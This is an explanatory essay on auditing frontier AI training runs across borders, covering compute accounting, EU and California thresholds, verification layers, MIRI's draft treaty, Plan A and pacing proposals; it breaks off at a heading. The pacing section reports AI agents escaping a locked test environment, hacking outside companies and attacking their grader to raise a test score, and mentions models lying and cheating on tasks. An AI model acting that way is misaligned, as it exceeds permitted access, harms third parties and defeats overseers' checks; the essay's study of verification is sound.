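# Auditing Frontier AI Training Runs Across Borders: Verification, Institutions and Timing

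## What auditing a training run means

An audit of an AI training run is an outside check on whether a company or government followed an agreed rule when it built a model. The auditor checks how much computation the developer used, on which chips, and with what data and code. In a cross-border audit, one state, or a body acting for several states, checks the training runs of another. No state does this today. The idea draws on arms control, where American and Soviet officials verified each other's compliance directly and where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks civilian nuclear programmes. People disagree on whether states need such audits for AI, whether they could work against a determined cheat, and whether anyone could set them up in time.

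### Inside a training run

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and code that combines them with an input to produce an output. Training means setting those numbers. A frontier training run produces a model that is among the most capable of its time, and usually takes thousands of AI chips or more, working together for months. The chips sit in racks in a data centre. A fast network connects them, because each chip does only part of the work and has to keep exchanging results with the others.

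In pretraining, the first stage, the network processes trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token at each point. The software then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The resulting model can continue a text fluently but is not yet much use as an assistant or a programmer. The next stage is post-training, an important part of which is reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as writing a proof or a piece of software, a grader scores them, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Inference means running the model to get an answer, during which the parameters stay fixed.

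Developers have been changing how they divide their chips among these stages. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) found that pretraining still took most of the training compute, but that the Chinese company DeepSeek had spent about 20% of the budget for its R1 model on post-training. They also warned that the distinction between training and deployment was disappearing. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, since the model has to produce attempts before they can be scored, and developers also use finished models to write training data for new ones. An auditor who finds a hall full of chips generating text therefore can't tell from that alone whether they are serving customers or helping to build the next model.

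### Counting the operations

The usual unit for training compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of the kind that neural networks perform in enormous numbers. For a standard language model, a single line gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the total compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the two parts of a training step. To make a prediction, the network uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 operations. Working backwards from the error to find how to adjust each parameter takes about twice as many, which adds 4. The formula suits "dense" networks, which use all their parameters on every token. For networks that use only some of their parameters on each token, N should count only the active ones.

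Take a model with a trillion parameters (10^12) and 16.7 trillion tokens (1.67×10^13). Then 6 × 10^12 × 1.67×10^13 comes to about 10^26 FLOP.

Converting that into a number of chips requires a chip's peak speed and the share of it achieved in practice. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models put the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at 989 trillion operations per second, or about 10^15. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, and 40% utilisation is a reasonable assumption. Each chip then performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second, or about 3.1×10^21 FLOP over ninety days (about 7.8 million seconds). A 10^26 FLOP run of that length therefore needs about 32,000 chips.

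Newer chips reduce the number needed. The technical report for the Thomson family of language models, *Thomson* (2026), gives the peak speed of Nvidia's B200 as 2.25×10^15 operations per second. At the same utilisation, about 14,000 B200s would complete the training run in 90 days.

The European Commission lets developers estimate training compute from either the model's design or the hardware. Parameter counts alone are misleading. In the Commission's worked examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5×10^22 FLOP, while one with 600 million took 1.3×10^23 because its developer trained it on eleven times as many tokens. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both the design-based and hardware-based estimates. If the two differ widely, either someone made a mistake or the chips did work that the company didn't report.

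However, the comparison depends on an accurate utilisation figure. *Thomson* reports measured utilisation of 85% in one stage of training and 56% in another, and its compute total is 2.2 times what a flat assumption of 30% would have given. The European Commission lets providers use any method that is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30%. That margin seems fine for deciding which models to examine more closely, but it is loose for an audit between rivals, because 30% of 10^26 is 3×10^25, enough to train another large model.

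Someone also has to decide which operations count toward the training total. The Commission generally includes all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. The total excludes safety tests, failed experiments whose results the developer discards, and the training of a "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a new one (distillation). These exclusions make sense for classifying a product. But chips running an excluded experiment may look much like chips running a secret training run, so an inspector would want the excluded work accounted for too.

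### Why compute became the handle

Building a frontier model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Of these, compute is the easiest for an outsider to find and count. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief from June 2025, gives several reasons. Frontier training needs huge amounts of compute, and the amount had doubled roughly every six months for a decade. The chips fill large buildings, and their speed and memory can be measured. A government can withhold chips from a buyer, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Production is also concentrated in very few firms, with the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC making about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips.

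In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper largely from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) preferred tracking chips to tracking electricity or algorithms. Electricity has too many other uses, and algorithms take up almost no physical space, so tracking either would intrude much further into ordinary life and business. Erben and colleagues add that a developer can estimate its compute before training starts, and that compute rises with cost, so a rule based on compute falls mainly on well-funded organisations.

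The argument for using compute is mostly that it is visible. None of this shows that compute is a good measure of danger, and more efficient algorithms and heavier use of inference have both weakened the link between training compute and what a model can do.

### The thresholds now in law

Two laws impose duties based on how many operations are used to train a model. One is the European Union's AI Act, which sets its threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model above that amount "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with "systemic risk". The provider can contest the classification, and the Commission can amend the threshold as technology changes. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26, arguing that 10^25 would cover too many older models.

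A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, run its own evaluations, order a model off the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that these powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

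It is less clear whether the Act covers models that a company keeps to itself. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that it may. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing inference, instead treats the Act's carve-outs for internal deployment as a gap. This matters for audits because a state worried about a rival would worry at least as much about models that never go on sale.

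California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. These developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and send the Office summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. Each breach can cost these larger developers up to $1 million.

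At the federal level, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 also required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Under both laws, crossing the threshold brings paperwork and scrutiny, but training remains legal. Treaty proposals often use the same unit to set a limit above which training would be banned. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement mechanisms, compares eight proposals and finds four with such a limit, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft treaty with the lowest limit, estimates that training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3×10^24 FLOP, three times what it would allow. The table below converts the main figures into chips, using the same assumptions as the 32,000-chip example.

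| Training compute (FLOP) | Chips needed for 90 days | What the figure marks |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | about 320 | Lowest ban among the treaty proposals |
| 10^25 | about 3,200 | Presumption of systemic risk in the EU AI Act |
| 10^26 | about 32,000 | Reporting duties in California's SB 53 |
| 10^27 | about 320,000 | Highest ban among the treaty proposals |

Neither law provides for checks between states. The EU has leverage over foreign companies that want European customers, but no government gains a right to inspect another's data centres. Even at home, regulators rely largely on figures that developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviewed the existing compute thresholds and found that no regime had an independent technical way to confirm a reported figure or to establish that a developer had disclosed every relevant run. Californian legislators seem to have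 anticipated this problem. From January 2027, a state department must review the law's definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who falls under them.

### Rule, verification and enforcement

Suppose two states agree on a rule that nobody may train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP without first passing certain safety tests. Verification is finding out whether each state follows the rule, and enforcement is what happens to a state that breaks it. Debates about AI treaties often confuse the rule, its verification and its enforcement, so an objection to one is mistaken for an objection to all three.

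Nuclear non-proliferation separates verification from enforcement. The IAEA checks compliance, and when it finds apparent non-compliance it refers the case to states, mainly through the UN Security Council, which decide what to do. Baker and colleagues follow that division and write almost entirely about verification. They acknowledge that verification may not be enough. An inspector might prove that a model was trained with fewer operations than the limit, but the model might still be dangerous because the limit was badly chosen. Or the inspector might find a clear violation, but the other parties might have no response they are willing to use. The possible responses that Baker and colleagues list include sanctions, export controls, suspending one's own compliance and, in the extreme case, cyber or military attack.

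Verification and enforcement partly overlap. A chip that blocks unapproved work does both, and a list of data-centre locations made for inspectors would also help someone planning a strike. Verification also doesn't always need to catch the violation itself. If a state turns inspectors away, the other parties can treat the refusal as a sign of guilt, as they do in the nuclear case, or the agreement can make the refusal itself a breach.

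### Four claims to check

Baker and colleagues describe the checking as a transaction between a prover, who claims to comply, and a verifier, who tests the claim. In an international agreement, the prover would be a government answering for the companies on its territory, and the verifier could be a rival government or an international body. Organisations with large amounts of compute would first declare which clusters they own and what they used them for. A second kind of declaration would cover model weights (the trained parameters), data and code. These are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, so the scheme assumes technology that lets a verifier test them without being able to take them away.

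The verifier then has four claims to establish:

- The declared training, and any other declared use of the chips, happened as the prover described it.
- The models, data and code in the declaration have the properties that the rule demands, such as a passing score on a safety test.
- The known data centres did no large-scale work beyond what the prover declared.
- There are no hidden data centres, and no large scattered collections of chips, that could carry out a violation.

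The scheme's main attraction is that if all four claims are true, no large-scale violation can have taken place. Each claim also rules out one way of cheating. With the 32,000-chip run, a company could hand over weights that did not come from the data it declared. It could describe the run honestly and hope nobody noticed that the model lacked a required approval. It could report 40% utilisation while its chips ran at 60%, which would free about 5×10^25 FLOP for something else, five times the EU threshold. Or it could keep another 3,200 chips in a building that no inspector knows about and reach 10^25 FLOP there within the same 90 days.

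A sensible cheat would choose whichever of these routes was least likely to be discovered. The whole system is therefore roughly as strong as its weakest part, and excellent checks on declared training are worth little if a data centre is easy to hide. A cheat might also split a violation into smaller parts, doing some unreported work in known buildings and some in hidden ones. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this with a buffer, such as setting the limit for each check at half the amount that would count as a violation overall.

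The scheme covers only large-scale compute, defined as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Covering smaller runs would require inspectors to intrude on small clusters and eventually on consumer hardware, and small violations would be hard to distinguish from measurement error. As a result, the scheme does not reliably cover small models, or a dangerous model run on a few machines. It is also hard to reconcile with the stricter treaty proposals, because on the assumptions used here, a ban at 10^24 FLOP would mean policing runs of about 320 chips.

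### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues group the possible methods into six layers. Each layer, if fully developed, would address all four claims by itself, so each added layer gives another, largely independent chance to catch a violation.

1. Security features built into AI chips could record what each chip ran, for confidential analysis later.
2. Network taps, which both sides would have vetted, could copy the data passing between chips so that the verifier can compare it with the declared work.
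3. Analog sensors such as power meters could show how hard the chips worked, while separate trusted computers repeat samples of the declared computation.
4. Whistleblower programmes could protect and reward employees who report violations through a confidential channel.
5. Interviews with staff could bring out inconsistencies between what different people say.
6. National intelligence agencies could search for violations with human sources, intercepted communications and cyber operations.

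These layers are at very different stages. States could start on whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work with relatively little preparation, and all three have precedents. It is unclear how well they would work, because if a violation needs only a few loyal people, nobody involved may be willing to talk. The layers that depend on hardware could provide much firmer evidence. Some chips already ship with versions of the security features, though these probably would not withstand a hostile government, and taps and sensors could in principle be added to chips already in use. Baker and colleagues sketched a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they found, but they expected that a determined state could get around all three hardware layers until much more research was done. When they wrote in July 2025, nobody had built or stress-tested many of the devices involved.

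## The case for binding international limits

States would be unlikely to build such a verification system to enforce a minor rule. Many of the people who want the strictest checks also want a treaty that stops the largest training runs altogether. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, published a full draft of such a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

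### From shared danger to a binding cap

The argument for binding limits starts with how developers train AI models. Training sets a model's parameters automatically, so nobody writes its goals, and nobody can reliably read or edit them afterwards. MIRI points out that current models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts to prevent it. It infers that developers are not on track to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the aims its makers intend, before someone builds a superintelligence. A superintelligence with unintended aims could kill or permanently disempower everyone, including the citizens of the country that built it.

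MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe "the most likely outcome" of building such a system with present methods, but the case for a treaty doesn't require a risk that high. MIRI argues that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, because governments already take strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. It cites a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform humans at everything. The survey shows that the worry is common among experts, but it doesn't measure the risk itself.

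The next premise is that one state's restraint achieves little. MIRI's draft estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but left everyone else unrestricted, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of a rival proposal called Plan A, is more hopeful about acting alone. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours (*AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*), he favoured regulating American companies first and then inviting China to match the rules, because Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress. If he is right, the six-month figure is too pessimistic, since a follower slows down when it has less to copy, but acting alone would still only delay Chinese developers.

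Voluntary promises fail for a similar reason. A company that holds back loses ground, and the danger remains if a competitor continues. MIRI notes that Elon Musk has said, in effect, that he joined the race because it would happen with or without him. Governments face the same problem, so MIRI concludes that the limits must bind every state and that rivals must be able to verify compliance without trusting each other.

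MIRI thinks leaders have no real incentive to cheat, because whoever wins the race dies along with the losers, but this deters only leaders who already accept the argument about alignment. A leader who thinks the system would probably be controllable expects to gain enormously from winning, which is why so much of the draft concerns inspection and force.

### What the draft would require

The United States and China would initially be the only members of an Executive Council that would decide by consensus. Either could veto the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would do the daily work. In an emergency, the agency's head could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

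The draft agreement treats training runs according to their size:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must report the run in advance, give the agency supervised access to all its code and data, and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission.
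- For models that predate the agreement, further training above 10^23 FLOP is illegal.

Older models have a separate limit because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these models have public weights, so nobody can stop people from using them, but large modifications still take a lot of chips. The agency could also grant exceptions, even above the main cap, for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

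The hardware rules measure computing power in H100-equivalents, with one Nvidia H100 as the unit. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a declared and monitored site. States would have 120 days to find, list and consolidate these clusters. They would then have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Large data centres could stay where they are and in private hands, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely.

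MIRI chose the registration threshold of 16 H100s to fit the training caps. Assuming 50% utilisation and a low-precision number format that speeds up the chips, 16 H100s need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The owner of an unregistered cluster could therefore train a small model, but training one large enough to be illegal would be impractically slow. The 120-day registration deadline looks unrealistic even on MIRI's own planning figures, given in an appendix, which have authorities registering clusters of 100 chips by day 100 but clusters of 16 only in the second year.

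Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. Factories they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the agreement would normally forbid chip exports to countries outside it. At declared sites, the agency would continuously monitor what the chips were doing, using inspectors, cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared work. Chips it couldn't check would have to stay switched off. It could also require slow connections between chips, because training with 2025 algorithms needs much more bandwidth than inference.

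The research limits cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for training across scattered sites, advances in making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. States also could not fund, teach or publish any research the agency classes as prohibited. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. The two leading powers would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this monitoring conceivable.

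If someone suspects a secret site, the Council can order a challenge inspection, and the host must allow access within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year. However, the Council decides by consensus, so as long as the United States and China are on it, either could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, and the agency must pass them everything it learns.

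A country accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council can then demand more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft authorises "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. These actions could target members and non-members, and other members would promise not to retaliate. A country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. MIRI acknowledges that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions.

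### Why the cap is so low, and why research is included

A cap of 10^24 FLOP is a hundredth of the level at which California starts requiring reports. MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. It therefore weighs the useful products the world would lose if the cap were too low against the possibility that a cap set too high would be fatal.

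The cap also has to account for better algorithms. MIRI's draft uses an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, released in 2025, took about 5×10^24 FLOP to train. At that rate, a developer could match it with a legal 10^24 FLOP run after about a year and a half. After a little over four years, efficiency would have risen about 100-fold, and a 10^22 FLOP run, which needs no permission, would achieve what once took 10^24 FLOP.

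MIRI wants to restrict research as well as chips because research can reduce the compute that AI needs. If only chips were limited, inspectors would have to cut the minimum cluster size they monitor by two-thirds each year to keep the same assurance, until they were checking home computers. Research progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate that MIRI cites, the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. A wholly different approach to AI might need few specialised chips.

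I find the logic hard to fault, but it relies heavily on the part of the agreement that is hardest to verify.

 MIRI concedes that a secret effort to develop an alternative kind of AI might involve only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

The last reason for a low cap is that a halt has to come before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Once a model can cause a catastrophe, or automate AI research, merely by running, inspectors must also police inference, which is much harder than policing training. MIRI judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable of this, and its draft allows them to keep running. That judgement is now more than a year old. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. If a model reaches that point before states sign, training caps will not be enough, and the draft contains little on how to control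 inference.

MIRI expects the halt to last until alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, even if that takes decades. Some AI companies hope to shorten the wait by having AI do the alignment research. MIRI calls this an irresponsible gamble because early systems may be unable to solve the problem, or may not be trustworthy enough to try.

### Plan A

Plan A takes a version of that gamble, under much tighter controls. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote it, and it comes from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for its AI 2027 scenario. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release on 9 July 2026. The primary text is a year-by-year scenario with policy supplements, not a draft treaty. The announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, describes the plan as a recommendation, in which American and Chinese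 action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Plan A begins with countries declaring their compute and pausing all new training runs while they negotiate, according to *Executive summary* by the blogger hardlyworking1. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who contributed some of the plan's text, describes the next steps. The United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips and move nearly all existing ones into data centres that both can audit. Training then resumes under a ceiling on capabilities, which the two countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, they pause when AIs are around the level of the best human experts, and set vast numbers of them to work on alignment inside secured data centres.

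| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | Fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP | Capability ceiling that rises, then holds at top-expert level |
| General AI research | Restricted | Published |
| Chips | Monitored, with no work on better designs | Rapid growth in audited data centres |
| Regulator | US–China council and a technical agency | Each country regulates its own companies |
| Superintelligence | Only once it is safe, possibly after decades | Around 2040, or later if alignment remains unsolved |
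| If the deal fails | Dismantling, sanctions and, as a last resort, force | Destruction of the compute built since the deal |

The plan's supporters reject a very long halt mainly because they expect any treaty to break down eventually. Astral Codex Ten cites New START, the American–Russian nuclear treaty that lapsed in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years. A long pause also gives a secret project time to catch up. The team estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a project using the untraced chips would need more than a decade to become a serious threat.

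But Plan A makes a breakdown more dangerous in another way. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, so a renewed race would go much faster. To address this, Plan A would give each side kill switches for the other's new data centres, or build the centres in third countries where a rival could destroy them without starting a war. That is a lot to ask of governments whose economies would run on those data centres. These safeguards matter because the plan's own analysis gives a 48% chance that the deal collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if states adopt the plan.

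Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that Plan A explains in detail how to make compute visible but not how the parties would decide what to allow. MIRI's draft includes decision procedures, but they let either power block almost anything.

### Would anyone accept this much intrusion?

One objection is that no free society would let foreign officials into its data centres and tell its scientists what they may study. MIRI's draft concedes that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but defends it as necessary if states want to prevent superintelligence. It also argues that the restrictions would affect few people, because hardly any hobbyist owns more than 16 H100s, companies would keep their chips, and military sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. On this view, limiting research makes it unnecessary to inspect ordinary people's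 computers.

MIRI also points to intrusions Americans already accept. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and slaughterhouses cannot operate without a government inspector present. These are good precedents for monitoring data centres, but the precedents for restricting research are weaker. The United States has treated nuclear weapons information as secret by default since 1946, even when private citizens produce it. The courts never settled whether that is constitutional, because in 1979 the government dropped the case that might have tested it. The government also used arms-export rules to restrict cryptography, then relaxed them in 1996.

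Plan A avoids most of this dispute by leaving research open, but this would give any secret project the same algorithms as everyone else. It would also leave consumer hardware alone at first. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that if production seemed likely to reach about twice current levels, the plan would have governments cap sales, require chips that cannot train AI, or both.

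## The case for staged pacing with outside evaluators

Some people who share much of MIRI's worry reject a halt. They prefer what they call pacing, in which frontier training continues but companies and governments can slow it down together. In a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared a pause to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not bolting on a rocket engine that nobody can turn off.

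### What the July letter asked for

Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July 2026, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signatories wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress.

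The letter's signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them (Fortune, 2026). They asked only for the ability to slow down later, so someone who thinks a slowdown is unnecessary today could still sign. The letter was also vague, and did not specify who would decide when to use the tools.

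The case for starting early is that governments are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. If governments wait to build auditing tools until everyone agrees they are needed, the tools will probably arrive too late.

### Amodei's three steps

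In September, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He names two developments that convinced him. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, a feedback loop known as recursive self-improvement.

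The second was a security incident at OpenAI, which revealed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents did this to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training.

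The damage was small, but Amodei is worried because the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is an extrapolation that assumes capabilities grow quickly while safeguards don't. There is firmer evidence that test environments leak. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic reported four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta also disclosed an incident.

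Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside assessors continuing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as the finished models.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals, so it needs government support.
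3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, China above all, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei calls this step the key to making any promise about pacing verifiable, and compares it to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

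The strongest argument for this order is that the early steps are useful even if the later ones fail. An evaluator inside one company can start finding problems this year, whereas MIRI's treaty achieves little until rival powers sign. If China later agrees to talk, governments will already have some experience of what inspectors need to see. The weakness is that the first step does not slow any developer down.

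Amodei is relying partly on competitors copying good behaviour, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic. He writes that "almost without fail" those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Because this is his own account of his strategy, it would be easy to overrate. The strategy also works best for practices that demand little of a company. A company that slows down while its rivals don't may lose the lead that made them want to copy it.

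He still thinks a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and developers can build AI safely. His main disagreement with MIRI is over the last reason, which MIRI rejects. Pacing might be enough if companies can learn to align their models with an extra year or two, but it only postpones the disaster if they need decades.

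### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Mascellino, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that stop models from accessing outside systems in unintended ways;
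- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

The third layer is close to Amodei's first step but weaker, because an auditor who visits once a year and reads documents would seem to satisfy it, while an embedded evaluator has continuing access. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and its four layers don't limit how fast a company may advance or give an outsider the power to stop a training run. Trump called the Accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

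Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The Accord's text mentions possible future laws, so it is consistent with both descriptions.

### Five principles for a law

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, and a second article by Parekh set out its five principles:

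1. **Risk assessments.** A company would have to assess each frontier model when it starts training or internal use, as well as at release, and disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could block a release or an internal training run.
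3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with employee-like access would become a legal requirement.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** A qualified agency would block the training or deployment of models that pass a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security.

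Parekh describes the second and fifth principles together as close to a licence to train, and thinks they received too little attention. That seems right. The EU can order a model off the market, and California can fine a developer for failing to report, but this agency could stop a model that no customer had used. Internal models matter a great deal because a company can use one to automate its research without selling it.

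The US government has already delayed models without any such law. Fortune reported that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials judged it similarly capable. Amodei instead wants a defined administrative process that would constrain the government, to avoid arbitrary and secretive decisions.

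The waiting period is the most novel idea. Research could continue because staff could keep using the previous model, so the company would lose only the new model's advantage over the old one. Safety teams would have time to study the new model before its work shapes a successor. But the waiting period would be hard to check from outside, because an inspector who counted chips could not tell which model was writing the research code. Someone would have to look at the company's internal usage records, which is a good argument for pairing the speed limit with embedded evaluators.

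Anthropic has adopted its own version, with a 14-day wait. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Parekh adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards. Amodei describes these voluntary measures as experiments, so the company has not promised to keep them.

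| | White House Accord | Anthropic's own measures | Amodei's proposed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | An independent auditor or evaluator | Employee-like access | Employee-like access, required by law |
| Who can stop a training run | The company | The company | A government agency |
| Wait before a new model improves the next | None | 14 days | 60 to 90 days |
| Force | "Morally binding" | Voluntary | Binding, if legislators pass it |

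On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed an alternative in which companies would share limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people and raise them only as they prove their safeguards. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September. But Parekh points out that the proposal included no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. Such an agreement would be hard to audit because Altman and Brockman didn't specify who would check compliance or what would count as a breach.

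Congress is the obvious body to enact Amodei's rules, although he intends the principles for state and foreign laws too. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation. Any bill will still need the signature of a president who prefers self-policing. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

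### METR inside Anthropic

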